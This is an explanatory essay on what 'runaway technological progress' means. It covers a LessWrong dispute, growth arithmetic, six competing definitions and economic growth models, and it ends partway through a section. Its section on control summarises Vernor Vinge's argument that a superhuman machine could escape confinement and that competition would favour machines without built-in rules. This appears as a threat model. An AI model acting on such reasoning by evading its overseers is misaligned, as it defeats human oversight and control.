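# Runaway technological progress: what the term means and whether people living through it can know

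## The dispute and the arithmetic of growth

Runaway technological progress is a loose term for technological change so fast, or so hard to stop, that it escapes whatever normally holds it back. Economists and writers on artificial intelligence use it variously to mean great speed, steady acceleration, a process that feeds on itself, the loss of human control, or growth that never stalls. The choice of meaning determines whether the industrial revolution counts as runaway progress and whether people living through it could tell.

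A short version of the disagreement appears in the comments on Vipul Naik's *Supply, demand, and technological progress* (2014), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future of AI. The main measures of computing hardware had been doubling every one to three years, and Naik asked whether this would continue long enough to bring about the Singularity. He took the term from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who uses it to mean computers thousands of times as powerful as humanity. Naik doubted it would, largely because he thought buyers would stop caring about further improvements. His 270-megabyte hard disk in the 1990s had filled up with ordinary documents, but by 2013 he had 500 gigabytes and no urgent wish for more.

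One reader objected that the money would go to other fields, and that growth there would eventually lead to growth in computing too. Naik accepted that progress might stall and then resume, but he didn't think this would be runaway progress. A commenter replied that the industrial revolution was runaway progress because the time it took economic output to double fell from 1,000 years to 15. The commenter granted that there were stalls along the way and that the growth rate eventually stopped rising, but held that the transition was certainly a runaway.

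An objector replied that runaway progress, by definition, does not stall. The first commenter asked how, in that case, you could ever know that you were in a runaway. The objector answered that "runaway" means unstoppable, in the sense that the process won't stop on its own and people have lost control over it, and that you know you are in one when you understand that you have lost control. The first commenter pointed out that clever people, such as the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, had believed this before, and added that they were arguably right, since people would now die if we gave up machines. The commenter then asked whether the objector would call it a runaway if growth sped up another 35-fold. The objector said not on that information alone, which was "insufficient data."

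### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. If the rate stays at g, the quantity doubles after T years, where

(1 + g)^T = 2, and so T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

For low growth rates, dividing 70 by the annual percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years. At 7% a year, a quantity doubles in about ten years.

Growth at a constant rate is exponential. Each doubling takes the same amount of time, although it adds twice as much as the one before. In superexponential growth the rate rises, so the doublings get shorter. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped path that looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling.

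In the table below, all three start at 100 and reach 200 after ten years. The superexponential quantity doubles in the first decade, then multiplies by 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 in the four decades after that. The logistic quantity has a ceiling of 1,000. The figures in brackets are average yearly growth rates over the preceding decade.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
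| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 (7.2%) | 200 (7.2%) | 200 (7.2%) |
| 20 | 400 (7.2%) | 500 (9.6%) | 360 (6.1%) |
| 30 | 800 (7.2%) | 1,500 (11.6%) | 559 (4.5%) |
| 40 | 1,600 (7.2%) | 5,250 (13.3%) | 740 (2.9%) |
| 50 | 3,200 (7.2%) | 21,000 (14.9%) | 865 (1.6%) |

An observer who measured at years 0 and 10 would get the same two numbers on all three paths. Even at year 20, the logistic figure is only 10% below the exponential one, a gap that poor measurement could easily hide. Naik also considered a slowdown to a linear pace, which would continue 300, 400, 500. This path adds the same amount every decade, so its growth rate keeps shrinking.

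Some superexponential equations grow much faster than the one in the table. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) explains one kind, hyperbolic growth, which occurs when a larger population produces more technology and more technology supports a larger population. The idea has some historical support, since world population barely rose between 2000 BC and 1000 BC but doubled between 1910 and 1960. The article starts with a world of 100 million people in the year 1 and a doubling time of 1,000 years. If we assume, for simplicity, that each doubling takes half as long as the last, the doublings take 1,000 years, then 500, 250, 125 and so on. Their total never exceeds 2,000 years, so the equation gives an infinite population at around the year 2000, a date called a finite-time singularity. Infinitely many people can't exist, so the equation has to fail before then, but it doesn't indicate when.

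### The numbers in the thread

Output that doubles every 1,000 years grows by about 0.07% a year. Over a 70-year life it would rise by about 5%, probably too little for most people to notice. Output that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.7% a year and would rise 25-fold over the same lifetime. The second doubling time is about 67 times shorter, close to the "roughly 65 times" the commenter quoted.

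These figures probably go back to the economist Robin Hanson, since the commenter linked to one of his talks. Hanson wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that world product had been doubling about every fifteen years over the last century, about sixty times faster than under farming. That puts the doubling time under farming at roughly 900 years.

However, a doubling time of 15 years is close to the shortest the world economy has had. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that lists successive doublings of world output from estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, shows the same drop from 1,000 years to 15 over many centuries, with only one 15-year doubling, which ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a more recent figure of about 25 years, or 2.8% a year.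 So the commenter's claim that the rate of growth had "stalled" meant that the economy was still growing but its growth was no longer accelerating.

The further 35-fold speed-up, about half the size of the earlier one, would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to just over five months. The economy would then double about two and a third times a year and finish the year about five times as large, which is a growth rate of about 400%.

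The commenter also asked about the growth *rate* rising 35-fold, which is a slightly different scenario. Thirty-five times 4.7% is about 165% a year, which multiplies output by 2.7 annually and doubles it in eight and a half months. Neither scenario resembles anything in the historical record. The two are nearly identical at low rates but differ at high rates, because growth then compounds so much within a single year.

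The objector didn't explain the answer "insufficient data", but a growth rate does leave out a lot, even when an economy grows fivefold in a year. It doesn't show how long the growth will last. Growth at that rate multiplies output by a little over 2 if it lasts six months, and by about ten million if it lasts ten years. A single figure also doesn't show whether the rate is rising, steady or falling, or what is causing the growth. An economy can grow quickly because it is recovering from a slump, because it is copying richer neighbours, or because its discoveries are speeding up further discoveries, and for a few years the rate might be the same in each case. On the objector's own definition, the missing fact is whether anybody could stop the process, which no growth figure shows.

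Whether progress looks like a runaway also depends on which quantity is measured. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, implies growth of 41% a year. Someone in the thread found it puzzling that computing power had grown at about this pace for decades while the economy's growth rate stayed the same. A person who watched only chips might have diagnosed a runaway that would not have been visible in economic output.

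Still, I would not be fair to the numbers to leave the objector's answer there, because it undersells them.

Recovery or catch-up can explain fast growth in one country, but the world has no richer economy to copy, and a fivefold recovery would be possible only after an enormous collapse. Growth that extreme would therefore rule out most of the ordinary explanations, though it could still end the following year.

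### Foreseeing, noticing, and knowing that it will last

The first commenter asked whether a runaway could be predicted and whether anyone could know they were in one. This combines three separate questions: whether people can foresee a runaway before it starts, whether they can notice it once it has begun, and whether they can know that it will continue.

A forecast has to rest on past patterns or on a theory of what causes growth. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used past patterns. He fitted three modes of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) to two million years of estimated world product, with each mode about a hundred times faster than the one before. He concluded that this "weakly suggests" a new and faster mode within the next century. The evidence is weak because the pattern contains only two transitions.

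Econlib (2008) quotes a later forecast by Hanson that a next transition like the past two would speed growth up 60- to 250-fold, and that world output, which then doubled about every 15 years, would before long double in between a week and a month. Those figures don't match, because speeding up a 15-year doubling time 60-fold gives three months, and 250-fold gives about three weeks. A week to a month fits a starting doubling time of six years, which is where Hanson's earlier essay expected the industrial economy to end up. So far the doubling time has instead lengthened, from 15 years towards 25, which is a reason for caution about the rest of the forecast.

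There might be some warning even if nobody can name a date. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose views Astral Codex Ten summarises, expects world output to double within a four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year. If Christiano is right, a four-year doubling would come before a five-month one.

Noticing faster growth depends on measurement, and can come late. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a pandemic or an economic crisis followed by growth that doubles the economy in seven years, and suggests that economists could respectably attribute this to catch-up and noise until about year five. By then output would be up 64%. The five-year figure is a guess that the commenter offered as a question, but it seems plausible for growth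 of around 10% a year.

The LessWrong scenario would be harder to miss. If the doubling time shrank by the same proportion every year and took 20 years to fall 35-fold, growth would reach about 12% a year after five years, 31% after ten and 400% after 20. Observers who needed five years to make up their minds would have time to do so before growth reached 400%.

The first commenter thought that nobody could know because of the objector's definition. If a runaway is something that never stalls, then recognizing one means knowing that growth will continue in every later year, and no record that ends today can show that. Evidence that people have lost control wouldn't settle the matter either, because a process can be out of control and still end, as when a fire that nobody can put out runs out of fuel. People can also be wrong about whether they have lost control, which was the point of bringing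 up Butler.

Knowing that growth will continue is the hardest of the three. Someone in 1975 with the list of doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth* (1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15) would have been right that output had accelerated over the long run, but wrong to expect the next doubling to be faster still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term trend.

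A slowdown doesn't settle the matter either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that keeping up with Moore's law is getting more expensive, but also that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. It says this time may be different, but "it's impossible to be sure."

Fitting a curve to the historical record won't help much without further assumptions. A comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity* points out that if you model population as a function of time plus an error, and don't specify the error, every function fits, whether it is an exponential, an S-curve or an arbitrary jagged line.

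Looking at causes is more promising. Naik did this by asking what buyers would pay for and how many other technologies would have to advance together to keep demand growing. But causes are also easy to miss. Naik reasoned from the disks that he and his friends needed at home, and a commenter soon replied that companies such as Dropbox had a huge demand for cheap storage.

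## What "runaway" has been taken to mean

People in the LessWrong thread used "runaway" to mean growth that speeds up, growth that never stalls, or growth that people have lost control of. Other writers use it for a process that speeds up its own causes, a change so great that forecasts fail beyond it, or just very fast growth.

The six definitions concern speed, acceleration, mechanism, control, prediction and permanence. Most of the writers below were defining related terms, such as "explosive growth", "takeoff", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity", which is partly why the meanings are easy to confuse.

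### Speed

The simplest definition of "runaway" is growth above a chosen rate. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in about two years and eight months. The economist William Nordhaus uses a lower threshold of 20%.

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra uses a similar figure, defining "transformative AI" as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year. She has also defined it as software that makes the world economy's growth rate ten times higher, a version quoted in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Because the second definition depends on the size of the increase, it matches the first only if the economy is growing at 2 or 3% a year beforehand. If growth had already slowed to 1%, a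 tenfold increase would bring it to only 10%, well short of Davidson's threshold.

Anyone with reliable output figures can check whether growth has passed a fixed threshold. The exact number is a matter of choice, but 20% or 30% hardly matters for judging the past, because the world economy has never come near either. The industrial revolution clearly falls short, since even output that doubles every 15 years grows only 4.7% a year.

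Paul Christiano tests for a jump in growth. He calls a takeoff slow if the four-year doubling described earlier comes before the first one-year doubling, an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling, and so on. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied this test to history by looking for times when output doubled in some number of years but had never before doubled within four times as many years.

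He found two cases. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no sign that it had ever before doubled within 24,000 years, though the records for that period are sparse. The period after 1300 AD almost qualifies, because output doubled in 300 years after 1,200 years without a doubling, but an earlier doubling rules it out. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

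The industrial revolution doesn't pass this test either. The doubling times given earlier fell 67-fold overall, but the largest single step, from 600 years to 200, was only threefold. This isn't independent confirmation, because those doubling times and Kokotajlo's figures both come mostly from Brad DeLong's estimates.

We shouldn't read too much into the failure, though. Christiano designed the test to distinguish two routes to an economy that doubles in a year, and such an economy would be far above Davidson's threshold on either route. We mainly learn from the test whether people would get some warning in the output figures first.

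### Acceleration

The commenter who called the industrial revolution a runaway based the claim on acceleration, which in the strict sense means superexponential growth. Davidson finds such growth in the long record of world output. The growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The doubling time therefore fell from about 2,300 years to 230, and then to 23.

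However, Davidson also reports that output per person in the United States, which economists often use to represent the technological frontier, has grown at about 2% a year for the last 150 years. Growth in world output accelerated well into the twentieth century, while growth in American output per person has shown almost no acceleration since 1870. Both can be true because world output also includes population growth and the growth of poorer countries as they catch up. We therefore can't say whether progress is accelerating without specifying which quantity we mean and over what period.

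Ray Kurzweil makes the bolder claim that technology grows exponentially and that the exponential rate itself grows exponentially. According to Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Kurzweil argues that growth is exponential because each generation of technology helps people create the next, and that the rate increases because people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Sandberg points out that Kurzweil's equations assume computing resources grow at a fixed rate, regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge also meant more computing resources, the equations would reach infinity at a finite date, which Kurzweil doesn't believe will happen.

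People also use "accelerating" more loosely. Sandberg's entry for accelerating change covers both exponential and superexponential growth. Exponential growth does accelerate in absolute terms, since the quantity adds more each year than the year before. But it grows at a constant percentage rate, so Moore's law, with its steady doublings, counts as acceleration for some writers and not for others.

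An economy's growth can accelerate even if each part of it grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing parts become a larger share of the total. Suppose that AI accounts for 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3% a year. Total output then grows by 3.1% in the first year, 4.4% in the fifth and 30% in the tenth, by the end of which AI makes up 43% of the economy.

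*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a related criticism of Christiano's test. AI might improve gradually but have little effect on output until it was about to transform the economy, in which case output would jump without a jump in the technology.

### Mechanism

On this definition, progress is runaway if it feeds on itself. The classic version comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

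In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

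Good thought an intelligence explosion could happen without a loss of control. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The argument has a gap. Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements might get smaller or take longer to find. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. In his strong version of the claim, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size.

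Progress runs away only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. If each leads to 0.9 more, a single improvement eventually produces ten in total, counting itself, and then the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117. Both cases involve positive feedback, but only the second runs away. If AI is already helping to build better AI, then there is feedback, but the average could still be on either side of one.

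The feedback doesn't have to involve machines. Davidson thinks the loop between population and technology, described earlier, broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. If he is right, the industrial revolution was a runaway in this sense until about then. But so were the thousands of years of farming before it, because the same loop was already running, though slowly. This definition therefore doesn't distinguish the industrial revolution from the farming era.

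Davidson thinks AI could restore the loop, because people could use extra output to build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three such loops, in which AI improves its own software, the technology of the chips it runs on, or the production of those chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, since it only requires training new models, and the chip production loop has the longest, since it requires new factories. Software improvements alone might drive an explosion, but Forethought acknowledges that this might never happen or might level off quickly. Even then, the other loops could speed up progress later.

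### Control

Progress might also be called runaway because people can't stop or steer it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a very broad version of this idea in *La Technique* (1954), which appeared in English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean all the methods people adopt for efficiency, in administration and propaganda as much as in engineering. He argued that people adopt a more efficient method almost automatically once it exists, and that each method creates problems that call for further methods. In his view, technique therefore keeps growing without anyone deciding that it should.

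The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought that people make choices and machines have no will of their own, but that the consequences of those choices pile up in ways nobody intended. He called this technological drift. Organisations also change their goals to suit the tools they already have, which he called reverse adaptation. For example, a school that can easily mark multiple-choice tests might come to value whatever such tests measure. Neither book's account depends on progress being fast.

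In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge uses "runaway" to mean both speed and loss of control. He describes the arrival of superhuman intelligence as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control." He argues that nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

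Vinge also doubts that people could confine a superhuman machine. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years for the prisoner would seem like about five minutes to the masters, and he has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He thinks strict rules built into the machine wouldn't help much either, because they would make it less capable and competition would favour machines without such rules.

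Still, Vinge thinks people might be able to steer the process a little by influencing how it begins, even though they can't stop it. He compares it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and says we have the "freedom to establish initial conditions." The objector in the LessWrong thread didn't distinguish between stopping the process and steering it.

I find Vinge's argument from competition plausible but too sweeping, since governments have held back some technologies, such as human reproductive cloning. Competitive pressure is weaker when a technology offers little advantage, and rivals can sometimes agree to hold back together. Loss of control is also hard to observe directly. If nobody has tried to stop a process, the fact that it continues is little evidence that it can't be stopped, and if an attempt fails, a more determined one might have succeeded.

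### Prediction

The word "singularity" entered this debate through a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The metaphor therefore fits a breakdown of prediction better than infinite growth. However, Ulam reports the end of a way of life, and we have only his paraphrase.

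Vinge said explicitly that prediction would fail at the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded." Von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technological progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed." He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to notice the failure of prediction. They could once set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable quite soon.

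Yudkowsky gives an argument for the strong version of this view, although he doesn't endorse it. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Likewise, to know what a superhuman intelligence will do, you would have to be at least as intelligent, so the future after its creation is completely unpredictable.

The chess example doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Vinge himself makes some rough guesses about life after the Singularity, mostly by comparing it with how people treat animals. Some broad forecasts could still hold even if detailed ones failed.

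Prediction can also fail without superhuman intelligence. Sandberg describes a model by the physicist Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly reset prices and quantities. In some versions, small uncertainties grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If an error doubles every year and a forecast becomes useless once the error is 64 times its original size, the limit is six years. Measuring twice as accurately at the start adds only one year. A market with no technological progress could have a prediction horizon like this, so a runaway defined this way presumably also requires the horizon to get closer.

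Vinge listed signs that people might notice before the Singularity. Automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, and ideas would spread faster. If the Singularity were not going to happen, computer hardware performance would begin to level off. But he thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

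### Permanence

The objector originally defined a runaway as something that never stalls. This conflicts with ordinary usage, since people still say a horse ran away even if it eventually got tired. The definition does have some logic, because if runaway growth could stop next year, we would learn no more about the future from the word "runaway" than from "fast".

The definition also depends on whether a stall means a pause, an end to acceleration, or an end to growth. World output has paused during wars and slumps, and its long-run growth has stopped accelerating, at least for now, but hasn't ended. So the industrial revolution wasn't permanent in the first two senses, and we can't yet tell whether it is in the third.

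Whether growth could continue forever is a separate question for growth theory and physics. If it can't, nothing would count as a runaway under this definition, which seems a good reason not to use it for everyday purposes. A weaker version would require only that growth doesn't end for internal reasons, such as running out of discoveries, so growth ended by a war or an asteroid could still count as a runaway. This version is closer to the objector's later explanation that the process "won't stop on its own".

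### Sandberg's nine meanings and Yudkowsky's three schools

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. The table shows how I matched them to the six definitions used in this report. The match is loose in several rows.

| Sandberg's meaning | Some of the proponents he lists | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | Acceleration, though it also covers steady exponential growth |
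| Self-improving technology | Gary Flake | Mechanism |
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Mechanism |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | None: it is an event that might cause a loss of control or prediction |
| Prediction horizon | Vernor Vinge | Prediction |
| Phase transition to new forms of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin | None: it is a change in kind, which could be fast or slow |
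| Complexity disaster | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | Acceleration that ends in a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis | The opposite of permanence |
| Infinite progress | Few, if any | Acceleration taken to its mathematical limit |

The inflexion point is the midpoint of a logistic curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. If the singularity is this point, it is the moment acceleration ends. The LessWrong objector would say that such a stall disqualifies a runaway, but here it is part of the definition. Yudkowsky dismisses this meaning for a different reason. He thinks a definition alone isn't a thesis, and asks what would follow from technology developing at its fastest.

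Infinite progress means a finite-time singularity, after which the equation gives no meaningful values. It therefore differs from permanence, which requires growth in every later year, however slow.

Yudkowsky sorts the discussion into three schools. Accelerating Change corresponds to acceleration, the Event Horizon to prediction, and the Intelligence Explosion to mechanism. Sandberg recognises roughly the same three groups within his nine. Yudkowsky says each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support one another. One can consistently hold that technology speeds up its own progress, that it may soon improve on human intelligence, and that the result would be very strange.

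The strong versions of the three claims conflict. Strong Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves, which let us predict with fair precision when new inventions will arrive. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of AI that is smarter than people, contradicts the strong Event Horizon, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion, under which progress should speed up sharply once machines do the research. Someone who cites all three strong claims as evidence for one coming event is therefore relying on claims that can't all be true.

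Neither classification has an entry for control or permanence, the two meanings the LessWrong objector relied on. Neither lists simple speed as a meaning either, although Sandberg notes separately that a singularity might be fast or slow. So it isn't surprising that the two people in the thread had trouble understanding each other. The singularity literature would have helped them with acceleration, but not much with whether a runaway has to be unstoppable.

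### Where the definitions come apart

An economy that grows by 5% a year for ever doubles about every 14 years and is over 130 times as large after a century. This growth is permanent, but it never accelerates or comes near 30%. It is also perfectly predictable, and a government might be able to stop it at any time.

Suppose that AI improves its own software until it runs out of computing power. World output grows by 3%, 6%, 12%, 24% and 48% in five successive years, then growth returns to 3%. The economy more than doubles in that time, growth passes Davidson's threshold in the fifth year, and feedback causes the acceleration. This episode is a runaway in speed, acceleration and mechanism, but it isn't permanent.

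Very slow change can be beyond anyone's control. In a farming economy that grows by 0.07% a year, better ploughs might spread from one kingdom to the next. A king who banned them would soon have less grain and fewer soldiers than his neighbours, so no king could safely ban them. This is Vinge's argument about competition, and it applies even when output takes 1,000 years to double. The LessWrong commenter's similar point about our dependence on machines also holds however slowly that dependence grew.

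Very fast change, on the other hand, might stay under control. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* suggests that AI might go from human-level to superhuman in only a few days and still be "fully controlled", if it had made the people overseeing it much more effective. If every computer scientist got 100 times as much done, they would do 300 days' worth of work in three days. The post therefore proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful safety work people can do during it, rather than by calendar time. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* raises the opposite possibility, that AI could bring about a point of no return before economic growth speeds up.

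Sandberg, drawing on a sketch by Yudkowsky, describes a case in which machines overtake people without accelerating. Suppose machine intelligence rises by one point a year on a scale where nearly all people fall between 100 and 105. For a century the machines seem hopeless, and then within five years they pass almost everyone. People might well lose control, and their forecasts might fail. Because the machines improve at a constant rate throughout, someone looking only for acceleration would miss what was happening.

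These definitions need different kinds of evidence. Sandberg thinks historical growth data probably can't support or refute either the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon, because neither has to grow out of a long-running trend. Growth data can help with speed and acceleration, and can show that growth has stalled. The other definitions need evidence about causes, about what people can stop, or about how accurate forecasts have been.

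| Definition | What someone would have to observe | When they could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | World output grows by more than 30% in a year, or doubles in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times that number | During, once the figures for the year or the doubling are complete |
| Acceleration | Several successive doublings, each shorter than the last | During, but only after several doublings |
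| Mechanism | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size | Partly before, from small-scale measurements of the feedback; otherwise during |
| Control | Serious attempts to stop or redirect the process fail, or everyone with the power to stop it has strong reasons not to | Before, as an argument about incentives; during, if someone tries |
| Prediction | Forecasting methods that used to work stop working, and better ones don't replace them | Warning signs before; the failure itself only after the forecast dates have passed |
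| Permanence | Growth continues in every later year | Never, though a stall would refute it once it happened |

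## What growth theory says about stalling

Whether progress has stalled depends on whether "stalled" means that it paused, stopped accelerating or stopped altogether. The commenter on *Supply, demand, and technological progress* who called the industrial revolution a runaway used the first two senses in one sentence. The "stalls along the way" were pauses, and the growth rate that "ultimately stalled" only stopped rising.

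Pauses matter least. Another commenter imagined the world halving the share of its output that it spends on computing research for ten years, then restoring it, while the whole economy doubles every decade. The commenter estimated that progress would be about 1.75 years behind after 30 years. If progress depends on total research spending, the delay is about ten and a half months, because a decade of research at the start is small compared with what a much richer world spends later. The delay would reach 1.7 years only if computing research stopped completely for the decade. Either way, a pause that would rule out a runaway under the objector's definition would hardly change where the process ended up.

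An end to acceleration and an end to growth are more serious, and economists have models of both.

### One equation, three outcomes

Much of the theory starts from a single equation for the growth of knowledge, which Sandberg gives in this form, apart from the letters:

A′ = aA^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and A′ is the amount people add to it in a year. The constant a covers everything else that affects discovery, such as the number of researchers. The exponent φ is the returns parameter, which measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up further discovery. If φ is 0, people add the same amount every year, however much they already know. Doubling the stock of knowledge makes discovery twice as fast if φ is 1, and four times as fast if φ is 2.

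Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

A′/A = aA^(φ − 1)

If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates. If φ is exactly 1, A drops out and the growth rate stays at a. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls, even though people may still add more knowledge each year than the year before.

Suppose knowledge starts at 1 and at first grows by 2% a year, so a is 0.02. The table shows the year of each doubling.

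| Knowledge | φ = 2 | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 69 | 100 |
| 8 | 43.75 | 104 | 183 |
| 16 | 46.9 | 139 | 300 |
| Growth rate by then | 32% | 2% | 0.5% |

With φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the value becomes infinite at year 50. With φ = 1, every doubling takes about 35 years. With φ = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 41 years, the second about 59 and the third about 83.

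Even the slowest of the three never stops growing. Its growth rate falls towards zero, but knowledge still reaches 100 times its starting level in year 900. Growth that ends needs a ceiling. Sandberg describes a world with only so many useful facts to discover, in which

X′ = r(K − X)X

Here X is what people know, K is everything they could ever know, and r is a constant. This is logistic growth. As X gets close to K, people find the remaining facts more and more slowly.

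Steady growth is a special case that requires φ to be exactly 1. If φ is 1.1, knowledge in the equation becomes infinite in year 500, and if φ is 0.9, the growth rate gradually falls. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson finds that many models of steady growth depend on such a condition, often without a good reason why the parameter should have the exact value required. This made him more inclined to think that the steady growth since about 1900 is temporary. It could be a transition from acceleration to slowdown, or a break between two periods of acceleration. It would take a long time to tell the three values of φ apart. After a century, knowledge would have grown 6.2-fold with φ at 0.9, 7.4-fold with φ at 1, and 9.3-fold with φ at 1.1.

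Some economists choose φ = 1 on principle. Sandberg describes a paper that rules out infinite knowledge at any future date and zero knowledge at any past date. The φ = 2 example fails the first condition, and the φ = 0.5 example fails the second because running it backwards gives zero knowledge 100 years before the start. Only steady growth, with φ = 1, meets both. Sandberg objects that nobody needs a simplified model to hold for all time, and that seems right, since an equation could describe two centuries well and be useless for the thousand years on either side.

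### People and ideas

The equation holds the number of researchers fixed. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer lets population grow with technology and gets a very different result.

He starts with output, Y, which depends on technology, A, and population, p. Land also matters, but the amount of it never changes, so he sets it to 1:

Y = Ap^α

The exponent α is between 0 and 1 because each extra person has less land to work with and so adds less output. Output per person is Ap^(α − 1), which therefore falls as population rises.

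Kremer then makes an assumption that goes back to Thomas Malthus. When income per person is above a certain level, ȳ, population grows, and when income is below it, population shrinks. Income therefore always returns to ȳ, and better technology leads to more people, not richer ones:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

If a third of output goes to landowners, α is 2/3, and technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

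The last ingredient is invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can then use the invention, because one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another farmer from using it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast. If g measures how inventive each person is,

A′/A = gp

Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

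p′/p = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, p, so the number of people added per year is proportional to p². This is the φ = 2 equation with population in place of knowledge.

Kremer's population figures roughly follow this pattern for a long time. In the year 1, the population was about 170 million and growing by about 0.06% a year. By 1750, it was 720 million and growing by 0.45% a year, and by 1960, it was 3 billion and growing by 2%. In the 1980s, however, the population was about 4.5 billion and growth had fallen to 1.8%.

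The Malthusian assumption would also explain why most people stayed poor for so long. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable*, tried to match a history in which technology and population rose for thousands of years while the average standard of living hardly changed, and then living standards rose sharply in less than two centuries.

Kremer looked for separate evidence in regions that had no contact with one another. Davidson reports that five isolated regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. But the more populous regions were also larger, so they probably had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking.

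The feedback can produce acceleration even if knowledge alone is too weak to do so. Following earlier work by Jones, Kremer considers the more general equation A′ = gpA^φ and argues that φ can't be above 1, because growth would then keep accelerating even with a constant population. Income growth per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but it did not rise nearly as much in the twentieth. He also checks whether technology alone could have produced the historical population pattern. This would require a φ of about 4, and the doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have made technology grow eight times as fast.

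Under some rough assumptions about modern growth, Kremer puts φ at about 0.4. With a fixed population, growth would therefore slow down. But when more technology also means more people, growth accelerates even if φ is 0. With φ at 0 and α at 2/3, each doubling of population raises the population growth rate by about 59%.

### How falling birth rates ended the acceleration

Davidson thinks this loop broke in richer countries around 1880. Extra output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer led to more people looking for ideas.

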